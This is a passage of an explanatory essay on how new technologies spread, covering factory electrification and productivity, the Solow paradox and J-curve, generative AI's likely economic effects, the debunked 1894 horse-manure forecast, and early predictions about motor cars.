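| Country | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–1919) | 5.3% a year (1919–1929) |
| Japan | 2.2% a year (1908–1920) | 4.3% a year (1920–1930) |
| Britain | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) | 1.9% a year (1924–1937) |

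Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew faster in all three countries as their factories electrified, so American immigration policy is unlikely to have been the main cause everywhere. But growth sped up much less in Britain than in America, even though British factories were about as fully electrified by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience dealing with high wages, and that American schools prepared workers better for the new factories. Motors probably made a large gain possible, while local conditions determined how much of it each country achieved.

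### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The blog post *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review, though many writers, including David, credit the New York Review of Books. The observation became known as the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox. American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

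In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. He later cited estimates by the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that computers provided less than 1% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990. American factories had electrified to roughly the same extent at the start of the century, two decades before their productivity surged, so it was too early to conclude that computers had failed.

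Economists disagreed about this comparison. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1999) reviewed several other explanations, including that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. He also objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices, so the history of electricity was a poor guide to how long computers would take to raise productivity. David answered that the real price of computer services fell by about 8% a year from 1987 to 1993, while electricity prices fell by about 7% a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. This is only partly convincing because the price of a given amount of computer performance was falling by about 20% a year. David argued more convincingly that the price of a technology does not determine how quickly companies can change everything around it.

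American productivity growth recovered in the late 1990s and stayed high into the early 2000s. This was the kind of delayed gain that David had thought possible, but the boom was short. In 2000 he expected further gains from small networked devices that people would carry with them, and from working at home. People did adopt smartphones and remote work, but the gains he expected have not followed so far. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that productivity growth has been modest even though smartphones and cloud computing are now mature technologies.

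David warned in 1989 that the comparison between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if people took it very literally, and he never claimed that a surge in productivity had to follow. In 2000 he added that the similar statistics were probably a coincidence and did not show that the same causes were at work. No one could tell from the history of motors how fast computers would spread or whether productivity would surge, because both depended on decisions companies and governments had not yet made.

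### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed part of this argument into a theory in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). A company that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to make complementary investments, such as training workers and designing new procedures. National statistics count the wages of the people who do this work but mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while companies are investing and too high when the investments pay off. On a graph, the gap between measured and true productivity growth dips and then rises, like a J.

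A hypothetical company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to reorganise the business for two years. In the second year the new procedures start to help, and each production worker makes 1.1 units. In the third year the ten return to production, and all 100 workers make 1.2 units each.

| Year | Workers making goods | Goods made | Goods plus value of reorganising | Measured output per worker |
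|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| First | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Second | 90 | 99 | 110 | 0.99 |
| Third | 100 | 120 | 120 | 1.20 |

The fourth column values the reorganisation at the value of the goods those ten workers would otherwise have made. By this measure productivity never falls, whereas the official figures show a 10% drop in the first year. In the third year the official figures show growth of 21%, but the true figure is 9%.

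Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate the size of these hidden investments. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment are worth, the difference may reflect its procedures and skills. When they included hidden investments related to computers and software, they found that American total factor productivity was about 16% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The method depends on share prices, which can also be high because a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

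A theory that predicts disappointing productivity figures at first is also hard to disprove, because a useless technology would produce disappointing figures too. Data from individual companies offer a better test. David reported that early studies found surprisingly high returns on computers, but that most of the excess disappeared once researchers accounted for training, skilled staff and reorganisation. This supports the idea that companies gain from computers largely through these accompanying investments.

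The factories fit the J-curve only loosely. Output per hour grew slowly before 1919 but did not fall over any decade. Output per unit of capital did fall sharply. Adding motors to factories that kept their shafts may have contributed to this decline, but it was already under way in the 1880s, when factories had hardly any motors.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or computer code. Baily and colleagues ask which kind of invention it most resembles, and use three inventions to show how differently technologies can affect growth.

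The light bulb made work safer and easier, but once every workplace had good lighting there was little more to gain. An invention like this raises productivity permanently but speeds up its growth only while the invention is spreading. If it makes workers 10% more productive and spreads over ten years, it adds about one percentage point to annual productivity growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

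The dynamo kept improving and led to further inventions, such as the new factory layouts. Each improvement and invention gave productivity another temporary boost, and because the boosts overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer. The microscope, by contrast, made research itself more productive. Such an invention can raise growth for as long as researchers keep using it to make discoveries they would otherwise have made later or not at all.

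Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence includes patents, what executives tell investors, what people ask AI systems about, and case studies of industries such as finance and health care. It mostly concerns what kind of technology AI is and does not measure its effect on the economy. The comparison with the microscope has become stronger since they wrote in September 2025, because AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, so progress may be slower in fields that need laboratories or clinical trials.

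At the time, the benefits were much clearer for individual tasks than for whole companies. Baily and colleagues cite one study in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI, and another in which programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. But they also cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which more than 80% of companies using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Kishtainy (2025) called AI's contribution to productivity modest so far and wrote that some people were already talking about a new productivity paradox.

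A large gain on one task can easily become a small gain for the company. If programming takes a quarter of the time needed to launch a product, halving that time shortens the project by only an eighth. Factory owners similarly saved a quarter of their coal but less than 1% of their costs. The survey also predates the agents of late 2026 and describes companies that had mostly added AI to their existing ways of working.

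### Whether AI will need as long

Companies can adopt software much faster than they can rebuild factories, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay this time. A business can give every employee access to an AI system within days, and improvements reach all of them at once. Delays also seem to be getting shorter. Kishtainy notes that Britain gained little from steam power until after 1830, whereas computers raised productivity much sooner after their introduction. Kishtainy expects AI's effects to arrive faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

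Giving employees access to AI is like buying electric motors for a factory, where the large gains came from rearranging the work. Personal computers spread quickly through offices, but David observed that many companies used them to produce better-looking documents and more reports while leaving the organisation of work much as it was. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, largely because of support and the time employees spent learning to use it. Companies also kept their old mainframe programs for decades because rewriting them was expensive, and those programs delayed change much as the old factory buildings had.

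AI could reduce this obstacle because agents can rewrite old programs, train staff and help design new procedures. In the earlier example, the owner kept the old factory because it cost $80 per unit, while a new one would cost $85, including $20 for the building and machines. If that $20 conversion cost fell to $10, the new factory would cost $75 per unit and the owner should switch immediately.

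Expert help did not remove the delay in factories. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation work for free. Unit drive still took until the 1920s to become the main system, because suitable machines were scarce and customers didn't want to scrap equipment that still worked. Companies that adopt AI face other obstacles that better software alone cannot remove. A hospital can get a new procedure from an AI system in minutes, but managers must still approve it, regulators may need to review it, and someone has to accept legal responsibility if it harms a patient. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect such obstacles to slow its effects for decades.

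New companies can avoid some of these problems. Electricity suppliers found it much easier to sell unit drive to firms building new factories than to firms with their own generators. In Japan, many small workshops had never owned a steam engine, and they went straight from hand work to machines with small electric motors. David and Wright report that by 1930 Japanese factories had moved further towards electric power than American ones. The largest early gains from AI may also come from new firms that organise their work around it, and established companies may have to follow or lose customers.

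The forty-year delay in factories is a poor forecast for software and other work done entirely on computers, where AI can handle much of the reorganisation and new firms can grow quickly. It is more relevant to hospitals, construction and manufacturing, where companies still have to replace equipment, get permits and change how people work together.

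## The horse-manure crisis and how much of it happened

While factories were switching to electric motors, horses still pulled nearly all the goods and many of the passengers within cities. Their manure was a serious nuisance and helped to spread disease. But nobody has found a source from the 1890s for the two best-known parts of the story: a forecast in The Times that London would lie under nine feet of manure, and a planning conference that gave up in despair.

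### Horses, manure and flies

In 1880 New York and Brooklyn, then separate cities, had about 1.76 million people and between 150,000 and 175,000 horses, according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*. Early twentieth-century sanitary experts estimated that a city horse produced 15 to 30 pounds of manure a day, about 22 on average. At that average, the two cities' horses produced between three and four million pounds a day, or roughly two pounds per resident.

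Railways made cities more dependent on horses. Morris (2007) explains in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that railways complemented horses as much as they replaced them, because wagons had to carry nearly everything that went by rail to and from the stations. In ten large American cities, the number of wagon drivers rose by 328% between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105%. Passenger travel also required more horses once omnibuses, and then horse-drawn streetcars, made it cheap. By 1890 the average New Yorker took 297 streetcar rides a year.

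For much of the nineteenth century, farmers paid for the manure. New York spent about $26,000 on street cleaning in 1803 and earned more than $29,000 by selling what it collected. Monthly Review's *Cesspools, Sewage, and Social Murder* reports that in 1846 the City of London, the capital's financial district, charged contractors £5,000 for the right to collect street dung. The market later collapsed as growing cities produced more manure and carters had to haul it further to reach a farm. Imported guano (seabird droppings) and chemical fertilisers also competed with it. By the end of the century, stable owners in American cities had to pay carters to take manure away. Morris writes that some heaps on vacant lots in New York were 40 or even 60 feet high.

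Manure harmed people's health mainly through houseflies, which bred in it and carried bacteria to food. In the late 1890s, insurance companies found that stable workers and people who lived near stables caught infectious diseases such as typhoid more often than the general public. People who lived near stables were probably also poorer, so flies may not explain the whole difference.

Contemporary figures for the flies and the deaths were little more than guesses. In 1900 health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated that manure from the city's 15,000 horses bred 16 billion flies a year. If horses in other American cities had bred flies at the same rate, the total would have been nine or ten billion a day, about three times Morris's estimate. In 1908 Harold Bolce, a writer campaigning to replace horses with motor vehicles, blamed manure dust for 20,000 deaths a year in New York, which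 would have been roughly a quarter of all deaths in the city. The Hoover Institution's *My Kingdom For A Renewable Energy Source* still repeats his figure of 20,000.

Jackson, in *Dirty Old London*, reports that 300,000 horses worked in London by the 1890s and produced about 1,000 tons of dung a day. That is a third of what the American per-horse estimate would imply, perhaps because it leaves out manure dropped in stables. The dung mixed with soot and ground-up road stone to form a sticky black mud. When the City's medical officer dried and analysed some, 57% of it was horse dung.

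### The forecast and the conference

The modern story comes mainly from *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an essay by the historian Stephen Davies published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American libertarian think tank. Davies writes that someone in The Times estimated in 1894 that nine feet of manure would cover every London street in 50 years. The first international urban-planning conference supposedly met in New York in 1898 and broke up after three days instead of the scheduled ten, because no delegate could see a solution. Davies gives sources for the numbers of horses and the amount of manure, but none for the forecast or the conference.

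Later writers made the story sound better documented without adding any evidence. Morris, then a doctoral student in transport planning, attributed the estimate to the Times and changed the date to 1950. He also added a prediction by an unnamed New Yorker that manure would reach Manhattan's third-storey windows by 1930. The futures blog post *parables and horseshit* (2007) quoted Morris's version at length and called the story "a beauty", though its author couldn't remember where they had first come across it. The University of Bath's *Horse manure will bury London 9 feet deep by 1950* (2017) presents the forecast as a Times headline, and the Hoover Institution quotes it as the newspaper's own words.

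People who disagreed about the moral of the story still repeated it. According to Dollars & Sense's *Sustainability and Horsesh\*t*, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner used it in *SuperFreakonomics* to introduce their argument that somebody would find a technical fix for climate change. Their favourite fix was an 18-mile hose that would spray sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. Elizabeth Kolbert attacked their argument in a hostile review of the book in The New Yorker in 2009, and she began the review by retelling the same story.

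In January 2018, Rose Wild of The Times wrote that the newspaper had never published the forecast. Its 8 June 1894 article contained complaints about dust and mud but no prediction of a crisis. A few months later, Bardi (2018) complained in *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* that a blog had linked to Wild's article while repeating the legend as fact. A failed search can't completely rule out a passing remark in another publication, but anyone who quotes the forecast should be able to produce it, and so far nobody has.

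The evidence for the conference is no better. Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, points out that it would have taken place several years before the first recorded urban-planning conferences. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020) reports that people at the time mentioned some kind of planning meeting, which apparently took place, but that nobody has produced its minutes. There may well have been a meeting in 1898, but there is no evidence that the delegates gave up because they couldn't solve the manure problem.

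### An earlier version from 1972

The Attic of Gallimaufry found no mention of a manure panic before Davies's essay and concludes that the essay created the legend. That conclusion may be right about the 1894 forecast and the failed conference, but the image of buried cities predates the essay by at least three decades.

The horse-manure comparison appears in *The Limits to Growth* (Passell, Roberts and Ross, 1972), a New York Times review of the book of the same name. The book used a computer model to argue that population and industry would reach their limits within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged. The reviewers thought the model assumed its own conclusion, because it let growth continue exponentially but put fixed limits on technical progress. They credited the British editor Norman Macrae with observing that extrapolating the trends of the 1880s "would show today's cities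 buried under horse manure".

Macrae was speaking hypothetically about what a naive forecaster in the 1880s would have concluded. He did not say that anyone had made such a forecast. Somebody may later have presented his remark as a real prediction and added a newspaper and a date, but nobody has traced how that happened.

Rochester's health officials came closest to making such a calculation in earnest. In 1900 they worked out that the city's horses produced enough manure in a year to cover an acre 175 feet deep. They were illustrating one year's output, not predicting that manure would pile up in the streets.

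### How deep the manure could have been

Rochester's figure makes it possible to check whether nine feet was plausible. No historical source contains the calculation that follows, and its result is only approximate. A pile 175 feet high on one acre has a volume of about 7.6 million cubic feet, or 508 cubic feet a year for each of the 15,000 horses. The depth of manure in a city's streets after T years is then

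depth = H × 508 × T × (1 − c) / A,

where H is the number of horses, c is the share of manure that carters take away, and A is the area of the streets in square feet.

London had about 300,000 horses. The County of London covered 117 square miles, and a reasonable guess is that streets took up a fifth of it. If the number of horses stayed the same for 50 years and nothing rotted, the depth would depend on the carters:

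| Share of manure carted away | Depth after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | about 12 feet |
| 25% | about 9 feet |
| 50% | about 6 feet |
| 90% | about 14 inches |
| 99% | about 1.4 inches |

For the manure to reach nine feet, Londoners would have had to leave three quarters of it where it fell for half a century. This share depends on the assumptions, but even if streets took up only a tenth of the county and the number of horses doubled steadily over the period, about a quarter of the manure would have had to stay in the streets.

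These estimates also err on the high side. Rochester's pile was only about a quarter as dense as water, so it probably contained a lot of straw and air, and traffic would have packed it down. The calculation also puts all the manure in the streets, although horses dropped much of it in stables. At Jackson's figure of 1,000 tons a day, the manure in the streets would have been about four feet deep after 50 years if nobody had removed any.

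Anyone in London could have seen that the forecast was wrong. In the first version, the manure would have risen by nearly three inches a year if none was carted away. London had relied on large numbers of horses for decades, so at that rate the manure would already have been several feet deep by 1894.

The horses that carted away manure added very little to the total, although some versions of the story describe a vicious circle in which a city needs more horses to remove the manure and those horses produce still more of it. A horse that hauled away just one ton a day would remove the manure of about a hundred horses, so carting would add only about 1%.

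### What cleaned the streets

Cities knew how to keep manure off the streets long before cars existed, but it was expensive. In the 1840s Charles Cochrane, a wealthy London reformer, proposed giving each sweeper a stretch of road and having them remove dung as soon as it fell. According to Jackson, a short trial in Regent Street and Oxford Street in 1844 delighted the shopkeepers. A larger trial funded by the City of London in 1852 cost nearly £12,000, more than double the usual contractor's bill, and the City soon went back to its old system.

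That system worked badly because the mud was worth less and less as fertiliser, so the contractors saved money by leaving it in heaps or sweeping it into the sewers. In 1867 the City replaced them with its own department and revived Cochrane's idea, using teenage boys who started on five shillings a week. About 200 boys worked there by the 1890s, and one admirer called the City an oasis in "the vast expanse of London mud".

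Conditions elsewhere in London depended on the local authority. At a meeting in 1899, the surveyor for Kensington recalled once taking 100 loads of mud from the Brompton Road in a day, and said it would now be hard to collect that many in a month. The main speaker, who had invented a street bin for dung, called London the dirtiest city in Europe and thought it was getting worse.

New York made similar progress after George Waring, a former army officer, took charge of its street cleaning in 1895. Morris writes that Waring turned the sweepers into a professional service "with tremendous effect" and that cities across the country copied the reforms. Asphalt paving also helped because workers could hose it down more easily than the broken stone of older roads, though horses slipped on it when it was wet.

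The electric streetcar reduced the number of horses a city needed. Streetcar companies began switching to cables and electric motors in the late 1880s, though those in New York and Brooklyn still used 22,000 horses and mules in 1890, perhaps one in seven of all the horses there. In 1892, two years before the supposed Times forecast, the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, wrote in Popular Science Monthly that electric power was cheaper than horses and much better for a city's health. Morris's claim that "no possible solution could be devised" is wrong for passenger transport, because American cities were already installing one.

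Traffic rules dealt with other problems that horses caused. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, and around that time William Phelps Eno began devising rules to reduce accidents. Morris credits Eno with the stop sign and the one-way street. These rules didn't reduce manure, but they later made it easier for cars to use the same streets.

Motor vehicles took over the remaining work and brought pollution and accidents of their own. In 1905 the London General Omnibus Company began mounting its existing buses on motor chassis. Traffic counts in New York first showed more cars than horses in 1912, and trucks replaced most of the horses that hauled freight in the 1920s. Nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributed to cleaner streets, but the popular version gives the car too much credit.

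### The argument that such problems solve themselves

Davies told the manure story to argue against restricting technology. He writes that forecasts of doom assume present trends will continue, but people change what they do when they have a reason to. As cities grew, feed and stable space became more expensive, which raised the price of transport by horse. Anyone who offered a cheaper alternative could make money, so inventors and entrepreneurs looked for one, and nobody had to know in advance what it would be.

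Planners, in contrast, can act only on solutions they know about. A government that had taken the manure problem seriously in 1870 might have limited the number of horses, which would have made food and travel more expensive. It could not have ordered anyone to develop the electric streetcar, because no one knew it would work.

Davies also rejects the precautionary principle, which he describes as a ban on any technology until someone proves it "absolutely harmless". Nobody could have proved that about the car in 1900, so under such a rule cities would have kept their horses and the flies and fatal accidents they caused. Davies's strongest point is that caution also harms people, and that this is easy to overlook because people are used to the harm existing technology does.

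Few supporters of precaution want a rule that strict. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government could follow that principle and still allow cars, while requiring brakes and speed limits.

Davies's account of prices also covers only part of the problem. Stable owners paid for hay and land, so rising costs gave them a reason to switch from horses. They did not pay when flies from the stable made a neighbour's child ill. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and market prices leave it out. City governments hired sweepers to clear much of the manure from the streets, and Jefferson credits the sweepers and regulation with solving the problem in most places well before motor vehicles were common.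 In the City of London, the public department did better than the private contractors, which counts against Davies's assertion that urban planners would "almost certainly" have made things worse.

Passell and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same image in 1972. They agreed that growth need not end in disaster, partly because rising prices encourage people to find substitutes for scarce materials. But they also thought governments should attack pollution directly, for example by requiring power stations to clean their smoke. They wrote that the future would be "grim indeed" if New York's electricity company could keep ignoring what came out of its chimneys.

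### Whether AI is the manure or the car

The manure came from an old technology, and new technology helped to remove it. People who use this story to dismiss worries about AI are comparing the harms of AI to the manure, but most of those worries are about harms from the new technology itself, such as criminals misusing it, workers losing their jobs or developers losing control of it. In this respect AI is more like the car. The manure corresponds to existing problems that AI might help to solve, such as diseases that doctors cannot yet cure.

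Davies's point that caution can cause harm still applies to this version of the comparison. If AI could lead to a cure for a disease, some people will die because of a delay, and anyone who wants to slow AI down should take those deaths into account. But the story gives no reason to think that AI's own harms will disappear. A New Yorker in 1912 could see that cars left no manure, but could not tell from this whether exhaust fumes were safe.

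The original comparison works better for some faults of present AI systems. Current systems sometimes make up facts, and someone who predicts from this that AI always will is making the mistake Macrae described, since a better system may not have that fault. The comparison doesn't help with harms that would grow as AI becomes more capable.

An optimist could reply that the remedies for AI's harms may be as hard to foresee as the electric streetcar was. Hardly anyone in 1850 could have described how cities would eventually manage without horses, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no solution existed. People who see no way to control a very capable AI system may be in the same position, and AI may even help researchers find one. This is a good objection to treating the lack of a known remedy as proof that disaster is coming. But it shows only that a remedy is possible, not how likely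 it is or when it might arrive.

How long people can safely wait for a solution depends on the harm. Manure built up slowly and in plain sight, and a city that neglected its streets one year could clean them the next. Sweepers and carts kept the problem manageable while engineers developed streetcars and engines. If AI replaces workers gradually, governments may have a similar amount of time to respond. They would have much less time if someone used AI to design a dangerous virus and released it, or if developers could not shut down an AI system that was causing serious damage.

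## What people in 1900 expected of the motor car

Electric trams were already replacing horses on passenger routes by the late 1890s, and many newspaper readers would have known of the prediction that motor vehicles would replace the remaining horses. Modern collections of bad forecasts mostly quote people who disagreed with that prediction.

### The people who expected horses to go

In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent men and women to describe life in a hundred years. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Don't Blame the Future* (2023) reviews their answers on transport. The answers included predictions that electric carriages would replace horses, that people would call for a blimp as casually as for a buggy, and that the trolley would solve overcrowding in cities. None of the 74 described anything like the later system of cars and highways.

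Edison was more definite in *Edison's Ships of the Air*, an interview in the New York World on 17 November 1895. He said the horse was "doomed" and that motors would soon drive the carriages and trucks of every large city, because feeding and keeping horses there was so expensive. He thought that in ten years a horseless vehicle would cost as much as a wagon and a pair of horses did in 1895.

Edison's price forecast was only a little early. In 1900 a work horse cost $225 to $250, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)*, so a pair with a wagon probably cost between $500 and $600. The cheapest small cars of 1905 cost about $650, and most cost far more. Ford's Model T, which seated a family, fell to the price he forecast in about 1914.

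Newspapers made similar predictions. *Horseless Carriages Are Clearing the Way*, published in the San Francisco Call in August 1898, forecast that the horse would become a curiosity in most of the world's big cities, perhaps surviving only in menageries and museums. It made an exception for San Francisco because of the city's hills.

The fullest description is in *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, which the Republican News Item, an American newspaper, printed on 24 August 1899. Its unnamed author predicted that every man would own a car and that people would keep bicycles only for sport. Electric buses would replace trams, and drivers would recharge their cars from coin-operated plugs in the street. The author thought the horse would survive for ploughing, racing and riding, but would no longer be "the chief bearer of man's burdens".

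John Elfreth Watkins went further in the Ladies' Home Journal in December 1900, predicting that by 2000 cars would be cheaper than horses were in 1900 and the horse would be "practically extinct". The first prediction had come true by 1925, when the cheapest Model T cost $260, roughly half the 1900 price of a work horse after inflation. The Saturday Evening Post judges it just barely true, because a new budget car today costs about as much as a work horse did in 1900, after inflation. Watkins was wrong about extinction, since people still keep millions of horses for riding and sport.

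### The doubters and the advice to Ford's lawyer

Some sceptics had good reasons. In April 1896 the New York Times, in *The Horseless Carriage*, reviewed a race held in Chicago the previous November. The road was poor and all the vehicles lacked power. The petrol cars were also noisy and smelly, and shook so much that they damaged their own machinery. The writer concluded that unless inventors fixed these faults, people would use such cars "to some extent until the novelty wears off", but expected somebody to fix them eventually.

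Others doubted that anyone would want a car. Francis Trevelyan, a devoted horseman, rode in an electric cab in New York and wrote in the New York Journal in March 1897 that it would never be "anything more than a fad". In the column, which Farm Collector reprints, he complained that a passenger always feels as if he is being shot down a chute. He also pointed out that a driver who got lost on a country road might run out of electricity, whereas a rider could spare a tired horse.

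Even some people in the car business were sceptical about cars. After a company announced a bus line between Chicago and St Louis in 1899, E. P. Ingersoll, the editor of the pro-car magazine The Horseless Age, called the idea of motor vehicles competing with trains over long distances "visionary to the point of lunacy". The car maker Alexander Winton reprinted the remark in his memoir *Get A Horse!* (1930) and explained that the pioneers had wanted to keep public expectations reasonable. Victor Smith of the New York Press also thought American distances were too great for the car, though he saw that it was already taking passengers from English railways. By 1950 cars accounted for more than 80% of passenger travel between American cities.

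The most famous sceptic is a banker who supposedly advised Ford's lawyer, Horace Rackham, in 1903. In the usual version, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong*, the president of the Michigan Savings Bank told Rackham that "the horse is here to stay but the automobile is only a novelty". Rackham ignored him, invested $5,000 and later sold his shares for $12.5 million.

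Nobody seems to have produced a source from 1903. An early version appears in *The Truth About Henry Ford* (Bushnell, 1922), an admiring biography published almost twenty years after the conversation, which calls the man only "a leading banker". The book is unreliable on dates. It puts the Ford company's first sale of a commercial car no later than January 1903, five months before the company existed. Rackham did invest and may well have told the story himself, but the exact words are probably a reconstruction.

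In Bushnell's version, the banker explains himself by taking Rackham to the window, pointing out that fewer people are cycling than a year ago, and saying that they will tire of cars in the same way. The American bicycle boom had collapsed by then. Edison had used the same comparison in 1895 to argue the opposite, saying that the bicycle had gone from a curiosity to a necessity in ten years and that the car would follow. Both men expected the car to follow the bicycle's most recent trend, which had little to do with whether a motor vehicle could haul goods more cheaply than a horse.

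Winton wrote in his memoir that his banker also called him crazy. He was writing 35 years later and the story flatters him, so the dialogue is doubtful. His account of the Goodrich tyre company is better evidence, because it describes what a business did with its money. Goodrich agreed to make tyres for his first car only if he paid in advance for the tyres and the moulds, since it didn't expect any more orders.

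### How fast cars spread

According to Morris, Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912. Cars first outnumbered horses in New York's traffic counts in 1912, seventeen years after Edison's interview. MOAH's *Horseless Carriage Days*, a museum's introduction to the period, reports nearly half a million registered cars in 1910 and notes that doctors and other professionals were among the first buyers. By 1929 Americans had about 23 million cars, or nearly one for every five people.

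Cars spread through the country faster than household electricity partly because buyers didn't have to wait for a company to build a line to their door. In 1897 Winton drove from Cleveland to New York, about 800 miles, in ten days. The roads were terrible and there were no petrol stations, but he could buy petrol by the pint or quart from drugstores.

### Steam, electricity or petrol

In 1900 it was unclear whether steam, electric or petrol cars would become dominant. The usual breakdown of that year's 4,192 American cars is 1,681 steam, 1,575 electric and 936 petrol.

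Steam engines were powerful and familiar, but a driver had to heat the boiler before setting off and watch the fire and the water level. Electric cars were quiet, clean and easy to start. Petrol cars had all the faults the New York Times had listed in 1896, and the driver had to start the engine with a crank.

The main problem with electric cars was battery weight. The Times reported that the best batteries weighed about 120 pounds for each horsepower-hour, the energy needed to supply one horsepower for an hour. It expected electric cars to succeed once this fell below 75 pounds, as long as the battery could also discharge in about two hours and was cheap to maintain. A pound of petrol contains more than seven horsepower-hours of energy. Even if an early engine wasted nine tenths of that energy, less than a pound and a half of petrol could do the work of a 120-pound battery.

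Long journeys also cost more by electric car than by petrol car. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile* gives the price of one electric charge as 60 cents, and says that petrol for an 1,100-mile trip had cost less than six dollars. An electric car that went 30 miles on a charge would have needed 37 charges for that trip, which would have cost about $22. It would also have needed somewhere to plug in, at a time when few American homes had electricity.

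Petrol cars then lost some of their disadvantages. Large oil discoveries in Texas from 1901 helped keep fuel cheap, and in 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric starter that made the crank unnecessary. Electric cars kept some customers in cities, such as delivery companies with short, regular routes.

Edison chose correctly at first, saying in the 1895 interview that a petrol or naphtha motor looked more promising than electricity, although someone might discover a better battery. By June 1899 he had changed his mind. The New York Journal ran an interview about the car he was planning under the headline *It Will Run by Electricity, Will Be Light*, and added that a child would be able to manage it. Edison spent years developing a new battery and had a reliable one on sale by 1909, a year after Ford introduced the Model T.

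### Wells and the spread of the suburbs

The English novelist H. G. Wells made the best forecast of how cars would change where people lived. In the first chapter of "Anticipations" (1901), he expected motor trucks, private cars and long-distance buses to take traffic from the railways. He thought horses would slow these vehicles down and damage the road surface, so companies would build roads for motor traffic only, with the two directions kept apart. Italy opened one of the first such roads, from Milan towards the northern lakes, in 1924. Governments built most of the later ones, rather than the companies Wells expected.

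In the next chapter Wells argued that a city's size depends on how far people can travel in the time they are willing to spend, which he took to be about an hour each way. Someone who walks at four miles an hour can live four miles from work. A horse at eight miles an hour doubles that distance and quadruples the area within reach, because area grows with the square of the distance. At thirty miles an hour, the area is more than fifty times what a walker can reach. Wells concluded that faster transport would make cities spread out and merge with the countryside, and that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in England south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

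He was right about the direction of the change and the reason for it. By 2000 about half of all Americans lived in suburbs. But the hundred-mile commutes he predicted are still too long for most people, and he expected city centres to remain places to shop, whereas many American shops followed their customers out of town. He was much worse at judging aircraft. He thought an aeroplane would probably fly before 1950, and the Wright brothers flew one two years after he wrote. He also doubted that flying would ever matter much for transport.

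### Quiet, empty and safe streets

Most other predictions about the car's effects were that it would remove what people disliked about horses. In February 1896, *The Horseless Age* expected motor vehicles to make city streets more peaceful, according to *Greg O's Garage*. The *Republican News Item* predicted that people would no longer need to go to the country for rest. This was reasonable for the vehicles it described, which were electric and ran on rubber tyres over smooth asphalt. But petrol engines and horns were noisy, and when New York set up a noise commission in 1929, traffic was the leading source of complaints. The *Republican News Item* also correctly predicted that streets would be much easier to clean without horses.

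Motorists also expected less congestion. Some advocates pointed out that a car took up only half the space of a horse and buggy. The Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* quotes a 1902 editorial in *The Car*, a motoring magazine, which predicted that traffic "would be facilitated by one hundred percent" because cars were faster as well as shorter.

The editorial was right about the space a single vehicle needs, but it left out the effect on the number of vehicles. If each one takes half the space but there are twice as many, the street is just as full. Cheaper and faster travel makes people travel more and lets them live further from work. In 1969 Paul Cherington, a Harvard professor of transportation, gave National Geographic the example of the Shirley Highway outside Washington. After the government widened it from four lanes to six, developers built blocks of flats along it and five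 times as many people used it. Cherington also said a truck crossed New York more slowly than a horse-drawn cart had sixty years earlier.

Edison had also promised that danger to life would be "much reduced", but not everyone agreed. Pessimists Archive's *Horses Were Self Driving* records that in 1896 the British writer Alfred Sennett warned that a driver would have to pay more attention than a coachman, because a car lacks "the intelligence of the horse". Sennett did not oppose the car, though. In his book on the subject, described in Alembic Rare Books' *Carriages Without Horses Shall Go*, he correctly expected motor vehicles to carry heavy goods such as coal and farm produce into cities.

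The danger was obvious within a few years. American Heritage cites an estimate in the North American Review that cars killed more Americans in the first half of 1906 than had died in the Spanish-American War. This was almost certainly too high, since later official figures put the total for all of 1906 at about 340, and the war had killed 385 Americans in action alone. But deaths then rose quickly. The American death rate peaked in 1937 at about 29 per 100,000 people, and annual deaths peaked in 1972 at about 54,600. Worldwide, road traffic still kills about 1.2 million people a year.

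### Whether horses were deadlier

Morris argues that horses were more dangerous than cars. He compares the 200 people killed by horse traffic in New York in 1900 with the 344 killed by cars there in 2003, when the city was much larger. He calculates that the death rate per resident was about 75% higher in 1900, but the census population of the whole city gives a difference of only about 37%.

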